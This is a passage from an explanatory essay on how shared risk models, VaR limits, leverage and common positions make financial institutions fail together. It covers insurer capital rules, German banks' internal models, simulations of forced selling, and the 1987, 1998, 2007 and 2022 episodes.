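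The evidence suggests that this result came more from the regulators' formula than from BlackRock's power over markets. Becker and Opp looked for signs that PIMCO or BlackRock had used their role to benefit their own trading and found none. They also found that the new loss estimates predicted defaults no better than ratings did, and concluded that the design of the system mattered more than the change of supplier. If regulators had required a larger capital buffer on top of the same estimates, the result would have been very different.

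There was also a reasonable case for relief in 2009, because without it many insurers might have had to sell mortgage bonds into a collapsed market. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that after the reform insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or raise outside money, but also bought more low-rated mortgage securities. The first effect justifies temporary relief for bonds that insurers already owned, but it doesn't explain why the NAIC made the relief permanent and extended it to new purchases. Becker and colleagues suggest that industry influence may have played a part, since large life insurers gained most, but they don't claim to have shown it.

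The regulators kept the power to change the result. In November 2012 an NAIC task force voted 11–2 for modelling assumptions that raised life insurers' capital requirements, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *NAIC Approves New Valuation Model for RMBS, CMBS Requiring Higher Capital Requirements* (2012). Under NAIC's *Reporting Instructions*, securities issued since the start of 2013 get a single category regardless of book value.

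Modelled categories can still be more generous than ratings. The latest review covered 17,000 residential securities. Of the newer BBB-rated bonds backed by jumbo mortgages, which are too large for federal backing, about 72% kept a zero-loss designation, according to *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (Ahmed, 2026).

The NAIC has also prepared to model collateralised loan obligations, which are tranches of pooled company loans. Its staff were technically ready in August 2025, but the task force's chair recommended waiting another year (minutes in NAIC, *Valuation of Securities (E) Task Force*, 2025). In October 2026, as part of the wider argument over capital, life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

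### German banks with their own models

Banks that model their own loans need less capital when their loss estimates are low, which was not true of PIMCO and BlackRock. The Basel II rules of 2007 let a bank use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default to set how much capital it had to hold against the loan. Under the simpler alternative, most company loans carried a fixed capital charge. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) adopted the model-based approach, but they made about half the loans.

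Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so a company might borrow from one bank whose models already set the bank's capital requirement and from another still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by estimating low. For the same company in the same year, estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, that cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

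In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates exceeded the low estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

Some of this could have been an honest mistake about a bad economy, but the banks charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the models implied. The gap was also wider at banks short of capital, and for loans where the rules left more of the modelling to the bank.

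Behn and colleagues stop short of alleging fraud. Risk estimates did not drop when existing loans moved to the new rules, and the worst errors were in loans made after the reform. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it. A model might have worked well on the loans used to build it and badly on the loans bankers sought once they knew what it rewarded.

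The capital savings led banks that adopted the model-based approach to increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. The increase was largest for companies with low estimated default risk, as the regulators had intended, but those estimates were also the most understated. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a study based on the same German credit register, found that lending at the adopting banks became more sensitive to the models' default estimates. Some of the extra loans may well have gone to good businesses, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the lower capital.

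The German banks had many different models, often more than a hundred in a single bank, but the errors did not cancel out because every bank gained from underestimating risk. Replacing one shared model with many separate ones therefore does not guarantee independent errors if the same capital rule rewards all the modellers for optimism.

### The case for common models

When an outside modeller estimates the loss on a bond using a common model, an insurer can't lower its own capital requirement by adjusting the estimate. Regulators can also compare insurers more easily, because two insurers that own the same newly issued mortgage security now get the same category for it. By contrast, a German supervisor who saw two banks report different risks for one company had to work out whether one bank knew more about the borrower or just wanted to save capital.

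Cost is another good reason to share risk models. In Becker and colleagues' 2015 data on property and casualty insurers with at least $100 million in assets, the median insurer had $367 million. A modelling team costing $1 million a year would take more than a quarter of a percentage point off that insurer's annual return. The far larger pension fund LACERA could rent a risk system for around a thousandth of one per cent of its assets. In Germany, the cost of building approved models kept most banks from using them, so the capital savings went to the largest banks. Cheap access to a good common model would help smaller institutions compete.

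Small investors probably get better measurement too. Valuing a mortgage tranche well means following thousands of loans through the payment rules in several economic scenarios, and a firm with two bond analysts is unlikely to manage this for every security it owns. Becker and Opp's results give this argument only partial support. The PIMCO and BlackRock estimates contained some information about defaults that ratings and market prices did not, but were no more accurate than ratings overall. The rating agencies are a demanding comparison, though, and a small insurer working alone would most likely do worse than both the agencies and the two firms.

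Central modelling makes known mistakes easier to correct. After the 2012 vote, for example, one change in assumptions applied to the whole industry. But a hidden coding error spreads just as widely. An investor can limit this danger by using the common model for reporting and another for choosing investments. However, the second model's results are harder to act on when the common model sets the capital charge. If an insurer's analysts think a bond is riskier than the official estimate implies, they can refuse to buy it, but a competitor that trusts the estimate will collect the yield while holding hardly any capital against the bond.

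## Why investors with the same model sell together

An investor whose risk limit depends on measured volatility may be forced to sell an asset she would rather keep when volatility rises. If many investors own the asset under similar limits, their sales push its price down, and the falling price raises measured volatility for all of them. Economists call risk that comes from investors' own reactions endogenous risk, as opposed to shocks from outside the market, such as a war or a failed harvest.

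### Ten investors and one limit

Suppose an investor's one-day VaR may not exceed $5 million at 99% confidence. At 99% the multiplier is 2.33 instead of 1.645, so her VaR is 2.33 times the asset's daily volatility times her position. Rearranging this gives the largest position she may hold, where L is the limit and z is 2.33:

largest position = L / (z × volatility)

At a daily volatility of 1%, she can hold up to about $215 million. If she holds that much and her estimate rises to 1.5%, her maximum falls to about $143 million and she has to sell a third. Any investor who starts at their own limit and makes the same revision also has to sell a third, whatever the size of L.

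Suppose ten such investors own $2.15 billion of the asset between them and estimate volatility from the last 20 trading days. The price falls 3.6% one day and recovers completely the next. Those two days still raise the 20-day estimate from 1% to 1.5%, so the ten investors have to sell $714 million.

The next step depends on price impact, which is how far a trade moves the price. Say every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. The first round of selling then lowers it by 3.6%, which adds another big move to the 20-day window and raises the estimate to 1.68%. The permitted position drops to $128 million. The price fall has already shrunk each holding to $138 million, so each investor sells roughly another $10 million. This second round lowers the price by only 0.5%, less than an ordinary day's change, and the selling stops with the price down 4.1% in all.

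In a thinner market, where $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the selling lasts three rounds. The price falls 10.5%, and the investors sell about half of their holdings. Doubling the price impact more than doubles the damage, because the larger first fall also raises the volatility estimate more.

Llacay and Peffer, in *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability*, simulated this process in a stock market with 400 traders. Half traded on the gap between the price and their own estimate of the stock's value, and half followed trends. As Llacay and Peffer raised the share of traders with VaR limits from zero to 100%, with 50 runs at each step, volatility and extreme returns both increased.

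Most of the increase came from runs with "VaR cycles", in which traders sell to meet their limits, keep their positions small while the bad days remain in the window, then rebuild and hit the limits again. A few traders hitting their limits had little effect on the price, so the cycles required many large positions close to their limits at once. They were most common at intermediate limits, since tight limits kept positions too small to move the price much and loose ones rarely forced anyone to sell.

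### Different time windows

Suppose the ten investors use five different windows, with two investors on each. The same two-day swing now affects them very differently.

| Window, in trading days | Estimated daily volatility after the swing | Permitted position | Share each must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.50% | $143m | 33% |
| 60 | 1.19% | $180m | 16% |
| 125 | 1.10% | $196m | 9% |
| 250 | 1.05% | $205m | 5% |
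| 500 | 1.02% | $209m | 2% |

Together they sell $279 million instead of $714 million. The price falls 1.4%, which is too little to start a second round. In the thinner market it falls 2.9% instead of 10.5%.

If volatility rose to 1.5% and stayed there, the selling would also spread out, giving buyers much more time to turn up. The investors with 20-day windows would finish selling their third within a month. Those with 250-day windows would have sold only 12% after 60 days and would not finish until a full trading year had passed.

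However, most of the improvement in this example comes from the slower windows rather than the variety. Ten investors who all used 250-day windows would sell just $100 million after the two-day swing, less than the mixed group. A slow estimate reduces forced selling even when everybody shares it, but an investor who uses one keeps nearly her whole position for months after a real rise in risk.

The economist Philippe Jorion used the same reasoning in 2002 to defend the Basel capital rules, which require at least a year of price history. Llacay and Peffer think he was right about those rules, because the instability in their simulations faded once windows were longer than about 23 days. The model in *When panic makes you blind* (2018) also became more stable when banks used a longer memory to forecast risk. But firms commonly use short windows for their traders' internal limits so they can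 react quickly when markets deteriorate. Forced selling is therefore more likely to start with those limits than with a capital requirement based on a year of data.

### Persaud's argument

In *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, Avinash Persaud (2000) warned that risk systems of this kind could defeat their own purpose by destabilising markets in which investors herd. He then worked at State Street, the bank that later bought the Charles River platform. He gave a fuller account in *Liquidity Black Holes* (Persaud, 2002).

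In Persaud's account, the problem begins well before any crisis. A VaR system makes a market look attractive if its prices have been calm and have moved independently of other markets. Investors with similar systems are drawn to the same market, and over time the position becomes crowded. As he puts it, "the observation of safety creates risk". The opposite also holds, because investors leave a market that looks dangerous and few remain to panic.

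When volatility rises, many of these investors hit their limits at the same time. They find few buyers for one asset, so some sell a second, which they had bought partly because it was uncorrelated with the first. Now both prices are falling. The measured correlation rises, which pushes more banks over their limits, including some that never owned the first asset. Persaud thought this was how the Asian crisis of the late 1990s reached countries that traded little with one another.

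A market is liquid when an investor can sell without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on differences between traders, and more traders help only if they add to those differences. Persaud imagines a market with two traders, where one always wants to sell when the other wants to buy. It is tiny but perfectly liquid. In a market of 10,000 traders who all want to sell at the same moment, the price has to fall a long way before any of them will buy.

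Persaud argues that many pension funds and insurers don't buy what the banks have to sell, even though they can wait for decades, because they use the same risk systems. Regulators had encouraged insurers and fund managers to adopt the banks' methods, and managers found it awkward to tell trustees that they used a system nobody else had. He imagines an investor who knows every January which ten currency trades will do best that year. With a daily VaR system, she still loses money in most years because the system takes her out of the trades before they pay off. This thought experiment has no figures, so it shows that a short-term limit can make a good long-term investor lose money, but not how often this happens.

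Persaud (2003) tested the idea in a second paper, *Liquidity Black Holes*. He used weekly futures data up to 2002 to see whether traders tended to sell after prices fell, which would deepen the fall, or to buy, which would cushion it. He expected the worst results in currencies, even though that market had the highest turnover, because a dozen banks with similar risk systems did three quarters of the trading. Traders sold after falls in 14 of his 15 currency results, but he reported the opposite pattern in US government bonds.

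The currency results are strong, but the bond results are weaker than he suggests, because only two of the nine are statistically significant. The test is good evidence that a huge market can lack buyers when they are needed. It doesn't show that VaR limits were the reason, because speculators who follow trends would also sell after a fall, even without a risk limit.

### The model of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand

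Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) model the same feedback mathematically in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. The institutions in their model care only about expected profit, not risk, so any caution they show comes from a rule that an institution's VaR may not exceed its capital. The other participants are value investors, who buy more as the price falls. The interest rate is fixed, and the institutions know the asset's true volatility, including the part that their own trading causes.

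Here the limit equals the institution's capital, so it shrinks with every loss, unlike the fixed $5 million limit in the earlier example. Suppose an institution has $10 million of capital and its VaR is 10 cents per dollar of assets, so it can hold $100 million of assets. If prices fall 2%, it has $98 million of assets and $8 million of capital. Even if volatility is unchanged, it can now hold only $80 million, so a $2 million loss forces it to sell $18 million of assets.

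*Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification* (2025) explains that such a rule is meant to stop losses from exceeding the institution's own money. The rule does this well for a single institution in a large market, but it causes trouble when many institutions follow it at once. Danielsson and colleagues call this a fallacy of composition, because the system is not necessarily safe when each institution is.

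In one illustration, outside news alone would produce an annual volatility of 40%. When the institutions have plenty of capital, volatility is below 40% because they can absorb shocks. As losses eat into their capital, volatility climbs far above 40%, and at that stage a lower price makes them sell rather than buy. If they lose all their capital, they leave the market and volatility returns to 40%. In one simulation, the price rises further with the institutions in the market than without them, and then crashes harder.

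When the model includes two unrelated assets, their prices also become correlated, because the same institutions sell both when their capital runs low. The investors' own selling changes the correlation here, whereas in the two-asset fund's case the modellers revised it. Investors can't foresee this change from prices in calm years. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that ordinary risk models underestimate risk in calm times and overestimate it in a crisis.

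Their other papers reach compatible results with different assumptions. In the simulations of *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), a VaR constraint made prices lower on average and more volatile. In *What happens when you regulate risk* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001), risk constraints reduced liquidity and amplified price falls, but they also made one form of systemic crisis less likely. So the models don't imply that markets would be safer without constraints.

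They are also much better at showing the direction of the effect than its size. Danielsson and colleagues chose numbers that roughly resemble volatile shares and left proper estimation for later. In a reply, *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, Mizrach (2013) asked whether the rise in volatility was large enough to explain the 2007–09 crisis. He also observed that the VaR constraint at the investment bank Bear Stearns did not seem to bind until the bank was already shedding assets, and that the level of VaR had little predictive value. A limit that binds only after a crisis has begun cannot have started it, but could still make it worse.

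### Copying, reputation and shared rules

Investors who sell in the same week may have different reasons, and those reasons may need different remedies.

Some investors copy others because they think the others know more. If a few respected funds buy a country's bonds, a fund with doubts may decide that they have found something it missed. The next fund sees even more buyers, and the crowd grows even though there is very little information behind its trades. Better public information about the country would help, because investors would have less reason to rely on each other's trades. But Persaud warns that investors who all receive the same news at the same time may also trade on it together.

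Other investors imitate to protect themselves. A manager who loses money alongside her competitors can blame the market, while one who loses money alone may lose her clients. Banks have a similar incentive, because governments are more likely to rescue many failing banks than one. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives this as one reason why banks become too similar, and adds that no bank considers the harm caused by its similarity to the others. Changing these incentives would require clients to judge managers over longer periods and governments to make group rescues less generous. More information about the assets wouldn't change them.

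In practice these two motives are often mixed. Kellard's (2020) review of research on hedge funds describes managers who discuss their positions within small groups of people they trust. They learn from each other's analysis but also want to look legitimate and keep their reputations. There is some evidence that hedge funds herd less than other large institutions.

Shared rules can make investors sell together even if they aren't copying each other or worried about their reputations. The ten investors in the example might never have heard of each other, and might all be sure that the price is too low, but they would still have to sell. Summarizing a study of German shares, the CFA Institute (2013) reports that much of the institutional herding appeared unintentional and could be due to investors measuring risk in the same way, particularly with VaR. The cautious wording is right because the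 causes of herding are hard to tell apart.

The remedy for shared rules is to change or vary them. Persaud wanted regulators to replace "high and common standards" with "high and diverse standards". A regulator could, for instance, approve a slower risk system for pension funds than for banks, and the funds' managers could then show that approval to their trustees. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* goes further and proposes licensing firms with deliberately different business models. But the German banks showed that variety alone is not enough. Diverse rules also have to be equally strict, and a regulator will find that harder to check than a single rule.

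### How diversification can make banks alike

Investors can also become similar by diversifying, which is standard advice in finance. Suppose there are two banks and two assets with independent risks. Each asset has a 90% chance of no loss, an 8% chance of losing 15% and a 2% chance of losing 40%. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its assets.

| | Each bank owns one asset | Each bank owns half of both |
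|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Diversification more than halves each bank's risk of failure, because a bank can now survive a 15% loss on one asset. But the two banks own the same portfolio, so whenever one fails the other does too, and joint failure becomes almost five times as likely.

Whether diversifying is better for society depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks at once. Suppose one failure costs society $1 billion. If a joint failure cost twice that, diversifying would be better, since it cuts the expected number of failures from 0.2 to 0.092. But a joint failure could cost more, for example because no healthy bank remains to take over the loans. At $5 billion, the advantage disappears. Above that, society is better off if each bank sticks to its own asset, although each bank would still prefer to diversify.

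Wagner's *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* derives the general result that full diversification is no longer desirable when systemic crises bring extra costs, and that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) study the same tension from a regulator's perspective. In their account, banks don't have to give up diversification, as long as they diversify in different ways. With four assets, for example, one bank could hold the first two and another bank the last two. Diversification would still lower each bank's risk of failure, but the two banks would no longer fail on the same day for the same reason.

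Smaller banks can create this problem too. Central Banking's *Individual bank diversification can increase systemic risk, researchers find* reports on a Monetary Authority of Singapore staff paper about Japanese regional banks. None of these banks is large enough to threaten the financial system alone, but the researchers warn that together they could be "systemic as a herd".

A shared risk model could strengthen this tendency, because its single set of correlations gives every investor the same estimates of which assets diversify a portfolio best. Two investors who follow its recommendations closely will drift towards the same holdings, even if they started with very different ones. Investors may not follow the model that closely, however, and many have a mandate or an index that keeps their holdings different.

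### A hundred investors who make similar mistakes

Market prices are supposed to be more accurate when more people help set them, because people's errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when they are correlated.

Say N investors each make an error with the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error contains N terms for the investors' own variances and N × (N − 1) terms for the pairs, all divided by N². This simplifies to:

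variance of the average = variance × [r + (1 − r)/N]

The second term shrinks as more investors join, but the first doesn't. With 100 investors:

| Correlation of errors | Share of a single investor's variance that remains | Equivalent number of independent investors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.1 |

If investors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging across a hundred investors reduces the variance about as much as averaging across two independent ones. Adding another 900 investors would lower the remaining variance only from 50.5% to 50.05% of a single investor's. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred investors are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. This matters because investors who build their own models still read the same news and use much of the same price history. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic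 Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) raises the same concern about AI traders that interpret markets alike.

These values of r are illustrations, and there is no published estimate for the clients of Aladdin or any other platform. The formula also treats all investors as equally large and assumes that their errors average out to zero over time. If everyone leans towards optimism, as the German banks did, that bias adds to the error the formula gives and doesn't shrink. A shared error moves the price, but it forces investors to sell only if they are also close to breaching their limits.

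### What can absorb the sales

Buyers without a short-term risk limit are the simplest thing that can break the chain. If they buy $500 million of the first $714 million that the ten investors sell, at the going price, only $214 million is left to move the market. The price then falls 1.1% instead of 4.1%, and there is no second round of sales. Persaud wanted regulators to regulate most hedge funds lightly for this reason, since they are free to buy when others have to sell. But many hedge funds invest with borrowed money. Llacay and Peffer point out that a fund's lenders may ask for more collateral when volatility rises, partly to control their own VaR, and the fund then has to sell as well.

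Investors can also avoid selling by staying well below their limits. One who holds $143 million when she is allowed $215 million doesn't have to sell when volatility reaches 1.5%, but she earns less in calm years and may lose clients to a competitor who uses the whole limit. Raising the limit to $7.5 million when volatility rises would also avoid the sale. Firms often tighten limits in a crisis instead, which is prudent for each of them. When Llacay and Peffer's traders did this, volatility under the worst combination of settings reached 70%, compared with 30% under fixed limits.

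A VaR rule doesn't always amplify shocks. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* models banks whose borrowers default more often in a downturn. The rule usually makes it harder for the banks to keep lending, but under some conditions it softens the effect of defaults on their balance sheets.

Danielsson and colleagues favour rules that make banks build up extra capital in good years and let them use it in bad ones. To show that capital is no help if a bank may never use it, they repeat the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Even if banks could use their reserves, they expect some forced selling to continue, because banks would still set their own traders' limits with a VaR formula and lenders would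 still demand more collateral in a downturn.

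## Four episodes of investors failing together

Investors may sell together because they share a risk model, but also because they hold the same positions, rely on borrowed money, or follow a rule that makes them all sell at once. Giving funds different models does little good if their lenders all demand money in the same week.

Four well-documented episodes had different mixtures of these causes.

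| Episode | Shared model | Shared position | Shared leverage | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Yes, similar formulas | Large American shares | Not needed | Sell as prices fall |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | In part, through imitation | Yes, many of the same trades | Very high | Risk limits at some firms |
| Quantitative share funds, 2007 | Probably, but untested | Yes, overlapping portfolios | High | Risk limits and lenders' terms |
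| British pension funds, 2022 | A common hedging method | Long-dated government bonds | Moderate to high | Demands for collateral |

Price movements after a sell-off give a rough clue to its cause. Prices should recover once the sellers have finished if they only needed cash, but should stay down if investors have decided that the assets are worth less.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a trading strategy, not a contract with an insurer. Pension funds used it to gain from a rising stock market while limiting their losses in a falling one. The firms that ran it used computer models based on option-pricing theory to calculate how much a fund should hold in shares and in cash at each level of the market.

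In a simplified version, a $100 million fund sets a minimum value of $80 million and holds three times its $20 million cushion, or $60 million, in shares. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and its cushion shrinks to $14 million. It may now hold only $42 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million of its remaining $54 million. Unlike a VaR limit, this formula makes the fund sell when prices fall, even if measured volatility doesn't rise.

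The main official account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired. It estimated that the assets under portfolio insurance had more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion. Under a typical model, a fund had to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. Pension funds that adopted the strategy usually bought more shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if the market fell.

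The market began to fall on Wednesday 14 October. The government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which hurt the shares of likely targets. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. The portfolio insurers' formulas then called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that the insurers had billions more to sell, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

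Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts that follow the value of the whole market, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. When futures became cheaper than the shares, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40% of futures trading excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares.

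The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Over four trading days, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of them changed hands.

The funds themselves could have stopped selling. One ended its programme at about 2 p.m. on Monday, after selling 13 batches of shares worth nearly $1.1 billion, and the market briefly recovered. But no single regulator was responsible for both shares and futures. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and large companies announced share buybacks that totalled more than $6 billion by that evening.

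The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after trading resumed. This is good evidence that futures selling was pushing shares down. It doesn't show that portfolio insurance was the only reason, because the pause also removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening investors in shares.

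The Task Force estimated that the formulas called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode. The portfolio insurers sold only a fraction of this. In the Task Force's sample of large institutions, they made 23% of Monday's share sales by value, while mutual funds made 29%. The CFTC (1988), the American futures regulator, doubted that futures selling and arbitrage had caused the crash by reinforcing each other. It thought this process explained at most a limited, short-term adjustment that resulted from a change in what investors thought shares were worth.

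Two other facts fit the CFTC's view. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened. American shares did not regain their August 1987 peak until 1989, which would be odd if forced sales had been the whole problem. Portfolio insurance therefore explains the speed of the fall better than its full size. The shared rule mattered most, because with slightly different formulas, every fund would still have had to sell on the same days.

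### Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund led by John Meriwether, who had run a celebrated bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two of the economists behind modern option pricing. In August 1997 it managed $126 billion of assets with $6.7 billion of capital.

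The fund looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart. The oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, split the income of a single business in a fixed 60:40 ratio, but Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than the ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares, a practice called short selling. A change in the oil price would affect both sides about equally, and the fund would profit if the gap closed. The gains on such trades were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to enlarge them. Its leverage in early 1998 was about 27, the same as the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year.

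MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, which is based partly on interviews with LTCM's partners and other traders, reports that the fund's success attracted so many imitators that together they held a "superportfolio" of overlapping trades. Managers at other firms told their traders, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" Some of the copying extended to models. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, recalled that less skilled traders watched what Meriwether's group at Salomon bought, then adjusted their own models until the models recommended it too.

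The selling began for reasons that had little to do with LTCM. In July 1998 Salomon's new owner closed the firm's American arbitrage desk after losses and left the selling of its positions to a department that wasn't accountable for the prices it got. On 17 August, Russia defaulted on its rouble debt. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets, while LTCM and its imitators mostly owned the less popular half of each pair.

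As the gaps widened, many firms with the same trades closed them. Some bank managers lost their nerve, and some hedge funds feared that their clients would withdraw money. Other firms reached their VaR limits. One trader complained that the accountants running some banks simply said, "Well, you've hit your risk limit. Close the position." Jorion, who had also defended the Basel capital rules, disputes that they made the selling worse.

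LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August and 44% of its capital over the month. On 2 September, Meriwether wrote to investors to report the losses and invite them to put in more money, and the letter was on the internet within minutes. Banks that had bought options from LTCM now had a reason to value them as highly as they plausibly could, because a higher value meant LTCM had to hand over more collateral before it failed. These valuations cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

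The banks could have stopped this together, but each was better off protecting itself. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called them to a meeting, where 14 agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. LTCM's partners and investors kept $400 million, about a tenth of what they had recently owned. An emergency interest rate cut by the Federal Reserve in October helped calm the wider market.

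LTCM's risk model underestimated the correlations between its trades. Over the previous five years, the returns on those trades had correlations of 0.1 or less, and the fund assumed 0.3 to be safe. In the crisis, correlations reached about 0.7. For thirteen equally large and equally risky trades, total risk is 59% of the sum of the separate risks at a correlation of 0.3, and 85% at 0.7. That makes the portfolio about 1.4 times as risky as assumed, which is serious but not enough to explain the losses. The individual trades must also have moved much further than the fund expected.

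Jacobs (1999) stresses extreme leverage and misplaced faith in mathematical models. MacKenzie replies that LTCM's traders had often built the models themselves and knew their weaknesses, and that many of the trades didn't need sophisticated models. He accepts that leverage made the fund vulnerable, but says this doesn't explain why so many unrelated prices moved against it.

His best evidence comes from comparing trades LTCM held with similar ones it didn't. A swap spread is the gap between the fixed interest rate on a swap, a contract to exchange interest payments, and the yield on a similar government bond. A general rush to safety should widen this gap everywhere. If forced sales by LTCM and its imitators also widened it, the increase should be largest where they had bet on the gap narrowing.

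| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | Average rise, June–July to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrowing | 0.40 percentage points |
| United States | Narrowing | 0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.07 |
| France | Widening | 0.06 |

MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions, and all nine fit his explanation. Five of them do not fit a rush to safety alone, and the other four may not either. The data came from the firm that LTCM's partners founded afterwards, and the partners had an interest in an explanation that made them look less reckless. But the pattern across countries is hard to explain any other way. Shared positions and high leverage therefore explain more of this episode than a shared risk model does. The model's main flaw was that it relied on prices from before the trades became so crowded.

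### Quantitative share funds in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. Because the two sides were about equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the funds. Yet several with excellent records lost huge sums in a week when the market was calm at first. Goldman Sachs's finance director described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve.

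Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy on American shares. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

If one share rose 3%, another fell 3% and the average was zero, the strategy sells the first and buys an equal amount of the second. It makes money when such moves reverse, as they often do. But if a large fund spends several days selling the same shares, the strategy keeps buying them as they fall. The strategy is therefore useful for detecting forced sales, even if no real fund traded exactly this way.

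The simulation also suggests why funds had borrowed so much. Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into the same trades. To match the 1998 return, a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 9. Khandani and Lo counted purchases and short sales together, so leverage of 8 means that $25 million of capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales.

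| August 2007 | Return without extra leverage | Return at leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with $100 million on Tuesday morning and constant leverage of 8 would have had $74.9 million left on Thursday evening. If it had kept its positions, Friday's rebound would have raised that to $92.6 million. If it had halved them on Thursday evening, it would have ended Friday with $83.8 million. Cutting risk could therefore turn a temporary loss into a lasting one, although a manager on Thursday could not know that prices were about to recover.

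Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund or bank trading desk suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales hurt other funds with similar portfolios, which then cut their own positions, either to stay within risk limits or because their lenders insisted. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date at some leading funds. The trigger remains uncertain because nobody has publicly identified the first seller.

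A later paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to look for the start of the sell-off. It identified one wave of selling on the morning of 1 August and another on 6 August, before the worst losses. It also found that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares began withdrawing money from that business on 8 August.

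No authority stepped in to buy the shares. The funds' lenders could have given them more time, and managers with enough cash could have kept their positions. Prices began to recover on Friday, probably because most of the forced sellers had finished or because new buyers had noticed the bargains. The quick rebound is the clearest sign in any of the four episodes that investors sold because they needed to reduce risk, not because they had changed their minds about the shares.

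This episode also has the most direct link to shared risk software. Khandani and Lo argue that standard factor models from suppliers such as Barra, Northfield and APT would almost certainly have given their users common exposures. But they did not know which funds used which model, so they couldn't compare the losses of users and non-users. The funds had also studied the same price histories and read the same research, which could have led them to similar portfolios without shared software.

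Khandani and Lo also imagine several large funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell those with even ones. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, the others lose money, even though the numbers are unrelated to the companies' performance. A popular position is enough to cause these losses, whatever model or belief made it popular. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions tentative, and their evidence that funds were forced to sell overlapping portfolios is much stronger than their evidence that a shared risk model caused the overlap.

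### British pension funds in September 2022

Many British pension funds have promised to pay their members a fixed income for decades. The present value of these promises moves in the opposite direction to long-term interest rates. Liability-driven investment (LDI) offsets these changes with assets that react to interest rates in the same way, mainly long-dated British government bonds, known as gilts. Pension funds often borrowed money to do this so they could cover more of their promises while keeping some of their own money in shares and other investments.

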